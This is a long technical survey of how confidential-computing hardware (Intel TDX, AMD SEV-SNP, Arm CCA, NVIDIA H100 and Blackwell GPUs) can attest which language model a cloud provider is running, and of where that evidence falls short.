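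A developer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, objects in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that on Azure the hardware attests Microsoft's code and not the customer's. Microsoft has published the source code of its paravisor, OpenHCL, and presents it as a gain in transparency. The 2026 TDX machines are Azure's first confidential VMs to use it. Outsiders can now search the source for flaws, but they still can't show that it produced the MRTD in a quote because, according to the developer, Microsoft offers no reproducible build.

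Google Cloud uses Intel's attestation more directly. MRTD holds the measurement of Google's firmware, and the runtime registers hold measurements of the rest of the boot process. Intel's certificates do not show whether the firmware is genuine, according to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, so Google signs the expected measurement of each official release. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how a verifier uses the MRTD value in the quote to look up Google's signed statement.

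This statement shows that Google released the firmware, but not what the firmware does. Google builds it from a private version of edk2, an open-source firmware project, and has published the compiled program without the source. CENSUS concluded that customers must either trust it blindly or reverse engineer it extensively. The Ritual developer reached the same conclusion and added that the build isn't reproducible.

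How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. If a small company rents a TD from Google to serve a model, the customer may reasonably doubt the company but still trust Google's firmware, since Google gains little from helping its tenant swap models. The protection is much weaker when the cloud company also sells the model, because the firmware then comes from the company the customer distrusts.

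Neither cloud supplies reference values for the kernel, according to Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025). Customers must either collect them from a VM they already trust or check only that Secure Boot was on. The Secure Boot check is easier but shows only that the kernel had an accepted signature.

| | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD covers | Paravisor and firmware | Firmware |
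| Record of the kernel | vTPM registers | Runtime registers |
| Signature over that record | The vTPM's key, which the hardware quote vouches for | Intel's quoting enclave |
| Source of firmware reference values | A known-good VM | Google's signed values or a known-good VM |
| Source of kernel reference values | A known-good VM | A known-good VM |

### Code that arrives in the hardware description

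The host also gives each VM a set of ACPI tables, which describe the virtual hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs with access to all of the guest's memory, including private pages. BadAML, an attack that researchers presented in 2025, uses these programs to run hostile code inside the guest despite the memory encryption. The Ritual developer reports that the company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP.

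Intel's reference firmware for TDs can measure the tables into RTMR0. This helps only if the verifier knows what the value should be, and the same developer says that Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables. A dishonest host could supply hostile tables along with genuine firmware, and the verifier would see an unfamiliar digest in the log with no official value to compare it to. CENSUS's failure to predict RTMR0 suggests that many verifiers will be tempted to ignore that register, which would leave them exposed to this attack.

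### AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves

AMD's SEV-SNP also protects a whole VM, but it uses a separate security processor on the chip instead of a quoting enclave. This processor computes a 384-bit launch measurement before the VM starts and signs reports with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for that key. SEV-SNP has no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers, so Google Cloud uses a vTPM to measure the bootloader, kernel and later software, according to its *Remote attestation overview*. Google manages that vTPM, so on its SEV-SNP machines the customer relies on AMD's signature for the firmware and on Google for the record of the kernel. A deployment can avoid relying on Google's record by including the kernel and initial file system in the launch measurement, as Asad and colleagues describe.

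AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated VMs that an AWS customer splits off from a larger VM. Their measurements cover the enclave's image, including its kernel and application. Amazon signs the measurements in a single document, so a verifier follows only one certificate chain, which ends at Amazon's root key. The Ritual developer considers this the cleanest of the three clouds' systems to verify, but does not count it as a hardware TEE, because Amazon's hypervisor provides the isolation and the memory is not encrypted. A Nitro attestation is useful for checking a model provider that rents machines from Amazon, but if Amazon itself is the provider, its customers have to trust Amazon's own claims about what ran.

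## Arm TrustZone and Arm's newer confidential computing architecture

Most phones and a growing number of cloud servers use processors based on Arm's designs. Arm's older TEE, TrustZone, isolates code but has no built-in way to attest it. The newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines and includes attestation, much as Intel TDX does.

### Two worlds on one processor

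TrustZone lets one processor switch between a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system. A bit called NS ("non-secure") controls which world the processor is in, according to Arm's TrustZone guide, *Learn the architecture* (2020).

The processor also marks every memory access as secure or non-secure. Arm suggests thinking of this mark as an extra address bit, so the same numerical address refers to a different place in each world. Secure-world software can make both kinds of access, but normal-world software can make only non-secure ones, and the hardware between the processor and the memory blocks any non-secure access that would reach the secure world's region.

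Suppose a banking app needs a signature from a key that the secure world keeps:

1. The app's library writes the request in ordinary memory, which both worlds can read. A driver in the operating system then executes an instruction called a secure monitor call (SMC).
2. The processor jumps to the secure monitor, a small program that runs at the highest privilege level.
3. The monitor saves the normal world's registers, changes NS from 1 to 0 and loads the secure world's registers.
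4. The trusted operating system passes the request to a trusted application, which checks it and signs the data. OP-TEE is one open-source trusted operating system of this kind.
5. The monitor switches back to the normal world, and the app reads the reply.

The trusted application has to treat every request as possibly hostile, because malicious software in the normal world could have written or changed it. The normal world's operating system usually controls when the secure world runs, so it can block the service, but it can't read the key.

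### Why attestation depends on the device maker

Unlike SGX, TrustZone doesn't support remote attestation (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*). Device makers add it themselves, using secure boot and keys they install at the factory.

Secure boot starts with code in read-only memory inside the chip. This code loads the next stage from flash memory and checks the maker's signature on it. That stage then checks the trusted operating system and the normal world's firmware. Fuses in the chip, which nobody can reset after the factory sets them, typically hold a hash of the maker's public key and a secret key unique to the device. A counter that can only go up lets the device reject an old signed version with a known flaw.

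As with MRSIGNER in SGX, a valid signature shows only who approved the software. The maker could sign secure-world software that issues false attestations, and the device would start it normally. The relying party therefore has to trust the maker to write sound firmware and protect its signing key.

### What Android key attestation measures

Android phones have one of the most widely used schemes of this kind. It lets an app's server check that a key is in secure hardware on the customer's phone. The server sends a random challenge, and the app requests a new key pair. Software in the TEE then issues a certificate for the public key and signs it with the phone's attestation key.

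The server follows the certificate chain to Google's root key and checks Google's list of revoked certificates. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to run these checks on the phone, where a compromised system could fake the result.

Besides the challenge and the key's properties, the certificate contains the operating system's version and patch date, a hash of all the data that Android's Verified Boot protects, and one of four boot states. Android's *Key and ID attestation* defines them as follows:

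| Boot state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The software passed every check, starting from the maker's root key |
| SelfSigned | The software passed the same checks, starting from a key that the user installed |
| Unverified | The bootloader is unlocked, so the software can be changed freely |
| Failed | The software failed the checks, and the other boot fields guarantee nothing |

The certificate contains much less information about apps. It can list the apps that may use the key, but Android describes this field only as the platform's "belief", and it contains no measurement of an app's running code. If an app downloads a language model and someone replaces the file, the certificate stays the same. The boot hash would cover a model that the maker installed in a protected part of the system, but the certificate still wouldn't prove that the model produced a particular answer.

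Arm's own format for smaller devices has a similar limit. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, specifies a signed list of software components, each with a hash and an identifier for whoever signed it. The bootloader measures these components as the device starts. The specification doesn't cover anything the device loads later, which would normally include a model.

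Android's experience also shows that attestation depends on keeping the signing keys secret. Some early phones signed their certificates with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone could forge them. Keys installed at the factory can also leak, and Android says some turn up on social media. Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days.

Newer phones instead receive short-lived certificates over the network, and phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. This method lets Google revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones.

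### Why large models seldom fit in the secure world

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that TrustZone typically provides only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory on phones and similar devices. Even a small language model with one billion parameters takes up about 500 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A device maker could reserve more memory for the secure world, but that would leave less for ordinary apps.

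A program can instead load a model into the secure world one piece at a time, but the constant copying and switching make this very slow. In the AttestLLM experiments, this method increased the time to generate each token (a word or part of a word) by an average of 473% for 4-bit models and 626% for 8-bit ones. Graphics processors (GPUs) are another obstacle, because many chips give the GPU fixed access to only one of the two worlds, and a GPU confined to the normal world can't read a model in secure memory.

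### AttestLLM: checking a sample of layers

AttestLLM leaves the model in the normal world and has a protected program check parts of it. This is meant to stop resellers from replacing the model that a device maker installed.

The maker first adds a watermark, a hidden pattern of bits, to each of the model's layers. It adjusts the weights slightly so that a secret set of inputs makes each layer produce outputs that decode to those bits. The training penalizes large changes to the weights to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

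On the device, a check takes place after every 100 tokens by default:

1. A timer in the TEE starts the check, and the TEE chooses a few layers at random.
2. The normal world copies those layers into protected memory.
3. The protected program runs each layer on its secret inputs and decodes the bits.
4. If every bit is right, the model continues. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

If the layers don't arrive in time, the hypervisor stops the model. It also monitors the model's memory for changes, so an attacker can't submit the genuine layers for checking while running another model.

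Zhang and colleagues tested the system on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, running Android 13. The checker needed far more memory than TrustZone normally offers, so they put it in a 512-megabyte virtual machine that Android's hypervisor protects. They ran six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters. The checks added an average of 9.3% to the time per token for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit ones.

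All the watermarked models passed. The unwatermarked versions failed but matched 55% to 81% of the bits by chance, so the system requires a perfect match. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on toxic conversations. When they changed four of its 32 layers, those four failed the check, and when they changed the whole model, every layer failed.

An attacker who changes only some layers might still escape, because each check covers only a sample. If a model has n layers, the attacker changes t of them and each check samples k, the probability of escaping r checks is:

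P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]^r

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each check samples 4 of the 36 layers, and a 1,000-token conversation includes 10 checks. Zhang and colleagues calculate the result for four changed layers, and the same formula gives the other rows:

| Layers changed | Chance of escaping one check | Chance of escaping all ten |
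|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 0.7% |
| 36 | 0% | 0% |

The result is therefore probabilistic, as it is when a customer tests a model's outputs. Replacing the watermark with an exact hash of each layer wouldn't change this, because the check would still miss the layers outside the sample. The formula also assumes that every changed layer fails when the system checks it.

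AttestLLM would be of little use to a customer who distrusts a model provider. It relies on the device's operating system being trustworthy, but a provider controls the operating system on its own servers. It also blocks a bad model on the device itself and doesn't produce a signed statement for anyone elsewhere.

### Realms in the Confidential Compute Architecture

CCA removes the limit on memory by protecting whole virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), a separate guide to CCA, describes how it extends TrustZone's two worlds to four:

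| World | What runs there | Memory it can access |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ordinary operating system, apps and hypervisor | Normal |
| Secure | TrustZone's trusted operating system and applications | Secure and normal |
| Realm | Realms and the program that manages them | Realm and normal |
| Root | The monitor that switches between worlds | All four |

A realm's owner doesn't have to trust the software in the secure world, because that software can't read the realm's memory.

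The processor keeps a table of which world each page of memory belongs to. It checks this table on every access and blocks accesses that break the rules, as eeNews Europe's *ARM details security in ARMv9 designs* explains. Pages can move between worlds while the machine is running, so a realm can grow to hold a large model if the server has enough memory.

The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) does roughly the same job as Intel's TDX module. The hypervisor has to go through it to run a realm, and it measures each realm. The Realm Initial Measurement, like MRTD in TDX, covers the realm's starting contents and configuration. Four Realm Extensible Measurements, like TDX's runtime registers, can record what the realm loads later. As with TDX, these measurements show which model the realm loaded only if the realm's software measures the weights.

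### A token in two parts

A realm's evidence consists of a platform token, which describes the machine and its firmware, and a realm token, which describes the realm. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, a draft specification, explain how the machine produces and links them:

1. As the machine starts, the bootloader measures the firmware, including the RMM. It sends the hashes to an isolated hardware component that acts as the root of trust.
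2. This component creates a key pair, the realm attestation key, and gives it to the RMM.
3. When a realm requests evidence, the RMM sends the component a hash of the public half of that key.
4. The component puts this hash in the platform token, along with the firmware measurements, and signs the token with the platform's own attestation key.
5. The RMM puts the realm's measurements and the verifier's nonce in the realm token, and signs it with the realm attestation key.

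The verifier needs both the realm token and the platform token. If an operator installed an altered RMM that reported the expected measurements for every realm, regardless of the realm's contents, the realm token would look correct. But the platform token would contain the altered RMM's hash, and a verifier that compared this hash with its reference value would reject the evidence.

*Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), another draft, defines a format for publishing those reference values, which are the expected measurements of the platform's firmware. Many companies build chips from Arm's designs, and Frost and colleagues let each one decide how to derive the platform's key. A verifier may therefore need keys and reference values from several chip makers, whereas for TDX it needs only Intel's.

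A later version of the RMM specification lets a realm's owner divide the realm into isolated parts called planes. One plane can run a virtual TPM that records how the operating system in another plane starts up. This arrangement resembles Azure's paravisor.

### Which server chips support realms

Fujitsu has implemented CCA on its MONAKA server processor, according to an October 2025 post on Arm's *Servers and Cloud Computing blog*.

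Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 could bring realms to far more customers. TechInsights' *Arm Neoverse V3 Heads to the Clouds in AWS Graviton5* (2026) reports that both chips use Arm's Neoverse V3 design. According to Arm, Amazon made its first Graviton5 machines generally available in June 2026, and Microsoft opened a preview of Cobalt 200 machines the same month. A machine with one of these chips can run a realm only if the cloud company has also installed the RMM and adapted its hypervisor, so customers need to check whether the company offers realms on the type of machine they rent.

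Running a large model in a realm also requires a safe way to use a GPU, which can read and write memory without going through the CPU. CCA checks memory accesses by devices, as well as by the processor, against the table of memory pages. Linux support came later than the hardware design. Developers posted the first patches for assigning devices to realms in July 2025, according to Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm chips.

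## NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell: extending attestation to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects a model server's code and data only while they are in the CPU or its encrypted memory. A large language model does most of its work on a GPU, which the CPU reaches over PCIe, the standard connection between devices in a server. The operator controls that connection, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that equipment for recording its traffic is common. Administrators of the host machine can also read an ordinary GPU's memory and change its settings. They could therefore replace a model's weights after the server program had loaded the right ones, without changing the virtual machine's quote.

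NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, has a confidential mode that closes this gap. The mode works only with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that the hypervisor still chooses which GPU to attach to the VM, so software in the VM has to get evidence from the GPU before relying on it.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works, and most of the firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, attached an H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server, modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

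### How the H100 starts in confidential mode

The H100 contains several small processors that run their own firmware. The first to start is the Foundation Security Processor, after code in read-only memory checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. The driver in the confidential VM then supplies two pieces of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first piece, which then checks the second. A third processor, SEC2, handles much of the security work that follows. If an operator installs altered firmware, the signature check fails and the GPU doesn't run it.

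The driver and the GSP next agree on a shared secret using an industry protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The protocol uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them derive the same secret from messages that don't reveal it to an eavesdropper. They then derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the H100's eight copy engines, which move large amounts of data. Each engine has four keys, because applications and the kernel use separate keys in each direction.

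The GPU also stops the host from reading or changing most of its control registers, which hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 megabytes of register addresses, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. The host could still read 1,042 locations, presumably so that it can manage the card. NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

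The same firewall keeps the host out of the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The model's weights and the user's data belong there. Once a GPU computing unit has used this region, the hardware blocks that unit from accessing memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious program can't write the data directly to memory the host can read.

### How data cross the bus

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, and the VM can't read the protected region directly. They exchange data through a staging buffer in the VM's shared memory. The operator can access that memory too, so the buffer should contain only encrypted or signed data. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the procedure, which for a user's prompt works like this:

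1. Software in the VM encrypts the prompt with a copy engine's key and puts the result in the staging buffer.
2. The copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into the protected region.
3. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted data at its normal speed.
4. The copy engine encrypts the output and puts it in the staging buffer, where the VM collects, checks and decrypts it.

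The weights take the same route when the server program loads the model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra work reduced throughput on the H100 by 4–8%.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces a short authentication tag for each message. An operator who changes one bit of the encrypted data can't compute the matching tag, so the GPU rejects the message. The sender and receiver also count the messages, and each message's encryption depends on its number. If the operator records message 41 and sends it again after message 42, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 43 and the tag doesn't match.

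### The GPU's evidence, step by step

The VM requests an attestation report from the GPU because encryption would not protect the data if the VM had exchanged keys with a fake GPU or one running flawed firmware.

NVIDIA fuses a secret device identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of some of its firmware, so a GPU that started with different firmware should derive a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

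The checks then proceed as follows, according to Gu and colleagues and to Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*:

1. The verifier, often a program in the confidential VM, sends the GPU a nonce.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which cover NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the type of GPU and NVIDIA's root key.
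3. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It checks the attestation key's signature on the report, and that the report contains the nonce.
5. It reads the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) from the report, and downloads NVIDIA's reference manifest for each. These are signed lists of the measurements to expect.
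6. It compares the report's measurements with the lists. The report has room for 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware, a setting or something similar.

A single mismatched record makes the check fail. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a known fault in which record 9 doesn't match, and advises customers to stop the machine completely and start it again. Google and NVIDIA were working on a fix.

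The verifier can also send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a signed result. Checking the report locally avoids relying on that service's result, but still requires NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

If all the checks succeed, software in the VM can switch the GPU to a "ready" state in which it accepts work. Users can also set this state by hand, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), so a working GPU doesn't prove that anyone made the checks. CENSUS found that the attestation report doesn't record the ready state. A customer who wants assurance needs to see the report or a verifier's signed result.

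### What the 64 records leave out

The GPU's report does not identify the AI model that is running. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a machine with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. For each GPU, the result lists the type of chip, the driver and VBIOS versions, the nonce, whether debugging is off, and whether the certificates and measurements passed. It has no field for the program that uses the GPU or for the model's weights.

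Suppose a provider advertises a 70-billion-parameter model, which at 8 bits per parameter takes up about 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. If the provider loads an 8-billion-parameter model instead, the GPU's firmware and settings don't change, so its measurements still match the expected values. NVIDIA couldn't list the right value for every customer's model in a manifest, and the GPU receives the model only after passing attestation.

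The CPU side therefore has to measure the weights. They pass through the confidential VM before they reach the GPU, so software in the VM can hash them and record the result in a runtime register. The verifier can rely on that record only if it has reason to trust the software.

The evidence about the driver is also weaker than it looks. The result lists a driver version and the verifier checks a driver manifest, but CENSUS points out that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, not the driver itself, which runs in the VM's kernel. A malicious driver could load NVIDIA's genuine firmware and then leak the session keys or tamper with the encryption. To rule this out, the verifier has to check the driver as part of the VM, using the launch measurement and the records of what the VM loaded later.

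### Why the two kinds of evidence must be bound together

A customer needs evidence about both the VM and the GPU, and also needs to know that they belong to the same system. The GPU's report doesn't identify the VM using it.

Suppose an operator has two machines. Machine A runs the declared server program in a confidential VM, but its GPU is in ordinary mode, so the operator can change the weights in GPU memory. The server program leaves it to the customer to check the GPU. Machine B has an H100 in confidential mode. The customer sends a nonce and asks for attestation evidence for the VM and the GPU. The operator gets a quote from machine A and a GPU report from machine B, using the same nonce for both, and returns them to the customer. Both have valid signatures and the right nonce, and every measurement matches, so the customer wrongly concludes that the model is running on a protected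 GPU.

*TEE.fail*, a physical attack on server processors, exploits this weakness by using a report borrowed from another GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

One remedy is to nest the GPU's report in the CPU's quote. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a service that does this. It rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous owners, so it can't assume that any of them are honest. At each check:

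1. A verifier sends a fresh nonce to the VM.
2. Software in the VM gets attestation reports from all the attached GPUs.
3. It combines these reports with other details of the machine and places them in the report data of a TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice it has to contain a hash of the material, with the full reports sent alongside.
4. The verifier checks the quote, the VM's measurements and the GPU reports, and confirms that the quote refers to those reports.

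The operator can no longer attach machine B's report to machine A's quote afterwards, because the hash wouldn't match. But the operator might still be able to pass machine B's report to the software in machine A before it requests the quote. Nesting therefore works only if the measured software gets the report from the GPU it uses. NVIDIA's driver can request the report over the encrypted session it has set up with the GPU, which is meant to prevent another GPU from responding. The customer relies on the CPU's evidence to show that the VM is running a genuine driver and a server program that requires this check.

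CENSUS linked the evidence differently in its tests on Google Cloud. Its server created a key pair and a certificate in the VM, and put a hash of the certificate in the TDX quote. The client then opened an encrypted connection to the server, checked that the server was using that certificate, and requested the GPU's evidence over the same connection. This shows that the GPU's evidence came through the attested VM, but the client still has to trust that the VM's software got the evidence from the right GPU.

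In April 2025, Intel's service for checking both TDX and GPU evidence did not work on Google Cloud. Intel now offers a combined check for up to eight GPUs. Its service verifies the TDX quote, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and puts both results in one signed document. However, Intel describes the two sets of evidence as collected independently, so the document alone doesn't show that they came from the same machine.

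Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a standard format that would make this explicit. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the format, covers confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. It includes an optional field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other ("true", "false" or "unknown"). A customer should refuse to send secrets unless the verifier has established that every component is both trusted and bound to the rest. The customer's software also needs to handle cases where the field is missing. The format is still changing, and Kostal (2026) published a revision in July.

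Even a properly bound result describes the system only at the moment of the check. Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of GPUs stays fixed afterwards and say the platform must prevent anyone from adding a GPU to a running VM. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, when the system starts. The service that Patidar and colleagues describe repeats attestation about every 72 minutes, which gives a dishonest owner less time to exploit a change.

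### What Gu and colleagues found on six data paths

All of this assumes that the link between the VM and the GPU is protected. Gu and colleagues identified six paths data takes across it and examined each for secrecy and integrity.

| Data path | How the GPU and driver protect it | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | They encrypt the commands and replies | It can read the queue's bookkeeping data, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
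| Memory transfers through the GSP | They encrypt the contents | It may be able to infer the size of a transfer from the time it takes |
| Reports of memory errors | They encrypt the reports | It can see when a new report arrives |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically | They encrypt most of it, but only sign the commands that set it up | It can read the set-up commands, and alter the pointers and completion signals that go with them |
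| Commands to erase freed GPU memory | They sign the commands but don't encrypt them | It can watch the erasing, and may be able to fake the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The driver puts encrypted management commands in a queue in shared memory, along with two unencrypted numbers that show which command to read next and where to write the next one. The host could change these numbers so that the GPU skips a command or carries it out twice. The queue is easy to find because its address table starts with the table's own address, so the host can scan memory for a page whose first entry points to that page.

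The host doesn't have the keys to write its own commands, so these weaknesses would probably help it disrupt a computation more than run a different model. Gu and colleagues describe the manipulations as possibilities and don't report using one to change a program's output. They told NVIDIA about all their findings and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data as well.

The researchers couldn't assess the most important path for an AI model, which is CUDA's transfer of weights, prompts and GPU programs. They saw CUDA's driver collect keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, and call standard encryption functions, as they would expect if it encrypts the data. But they couldn't follow what it did next, and they call their description of how it protects each kind of data "reasoned speculation".

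Closed firmware creates a similar problem on the GPU. The researchers couldn't establish which of its processors produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk attributed this to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. A matching measurement shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA released, but outsiders can't examine the source code to check that it does what NVIDIA says. They have to rely on NVIDIA, much as they rely on Google for the firmware of its confidential VMs.

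### Does the GPU encrypt its memory?

Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its memory. Patidar and colleagues write that the GPU's report confirms that it has "hardware memory encryption active". This appears to be wrong for the H100, which encrypts data as it leaves the protected region but keeps it unencrypted inside.

The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so the wires between them are much harder to reach than those of ordinary server memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic on the PCIe bus, but not sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues count opening the package to tap the memory as a sophisticated attack, and say the attempt would probably destroy the chip.

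According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts the data it exchanges with those chips. The notes contain no such statement about the H100 or about the B200, a Blackwell GPU for large servers. Sharing the Blackwell architecture with the RTX PRO 6000 isn't enough to show that the B200 also encrypts its memory.

### Several GPUs in one protected system

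A model too large for one GPU raises a further problem, because the GPUs that share it exchange intermediate results as they work on each token, mostly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it needs at least six 80-gigabyte H100s.

At first, the H100's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA says attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs. This mode still encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, because encrypting it would have slowed the GPUs too much. An operator who managed to tap or alter the NVLink traffic could read the intermediate results, or change them and so change the model's answers,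 and the attestation report would look the same in either case.

Blackwell can also encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support arrived later than the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share one VM with NVLink encrypted. In its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA supported only one B200 per VM and called this a temporary limit. By 2026 it listed support for up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which the customer checks a TDX quote together with the GPUs' reports.

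| System | GPUs per confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200, software of August 2025 | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| B200 or B300, software of 2026 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Blackwell's other main advance is direct access to the VM's private memory. The CPU and GPU would encrypt the PCIe connection itself, so software would no longer need to copy everything through a staging buffer. This should be faster. It should also be safer, since most of the weaknesses Gu and colleagues found were in data that the driver had left unprotected in shared memory. NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first GPU capable of this, but the CPU, the operating system and any switch between the CPU and GPU must support it too. With version 590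 of NVIDIA's driver, both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for encrypting PCIe connections and authenticating devices, and Linux developers planned to add the rest in later versions.

NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is designed to extend the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs and the connections between them. This would be large enough for models that don't fit on eight GPUs. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running confidential workloads, listed Hopper and Blackwell as supported and Rubin as still to come.

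## From a measurement to a named model and a particular answer

A valid quote shows that a genuine machine loaded software with certain hashes. The customer wants to know that a named model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the answer on the screen. To get from one to the other, the customer needs:

1. published source code for the server software
2. a build process that links this source to the measured program
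3. a public log of the expected measurements
4. a hash of the model's weights, checked when the server loads them
5. fixed serving settings
6. a key, generated inside the TEE, that protects the connection or signs the answer

### From source code to the measured program

If the provider supplies its own reference values, a match shows only that it is running the program it chose to list. To find out what that program does, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program was built from that code.

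A reproducible build makes the second step possible. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) defines a build as reproducible if the same source and dependencies always produce bit-for-bit identical files, on any machine. An outsider can then compile the published source and compare the result's measurement with the one in the quote. Most customers will never do this, but they can rely on independent groups that rebuild the program and publish the resulting hashes, as *Reproducible Builds* suggests.

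Ordinary builds often fail to match because compilers insert the date or the name of the folder they ran in, and different machines process files in different orders. Outsiders also can't reproduce the secret material that some developers put in the enclave.

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE applications from a public list of SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Developers had published both the source code and a reference measurement for only 27 of them. The researchers compiled 25 of those and reproduced the measurements of ten. For three of the ten, they needed unpublished information from the developers, so someone with only public information could have checked just seven of the 115. Many of these applications are small SGX projects, so the result may not apply to large AI services. Still, it suggests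 that people usually can't trace a valid quote back to source code.

An attested build doesn't need to produce identical output each time. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a system from their company, Confidential.ai, that compiles programs inside a confidential VM. The system writes a document listing the source version, dependencies, compiler and hash of the finished program, and puts a hash of this document in the report data of the VM's attestation. The customer can then check one signature and a few hashes without compiling anything. The customer still needs a reference value for the build machine, so Arko and Asad made that machine's software reproducible. The disadvantage is that the customer has to trust TEE hardware twice, for the build and for the server.

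This method also works for a provider that wants to keep its source secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which the build system publishes a hash of the source along with the finished program's measurement, but keeps the source and the program private. If an auditor has read the source under a confidentiality agreement and publishes the same hash, customers can link the auditor's review to the running program.

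### A public log of measurements

A provider that controls the list of reference values could give one customer a different value from everyone else, or run another program for a week and then delete its entry. An append-only log, whose keeper can add entries but not change or remove them, makes this much harder to hide. The customer's software rejects any measurement that comes without proof that it is in the log.

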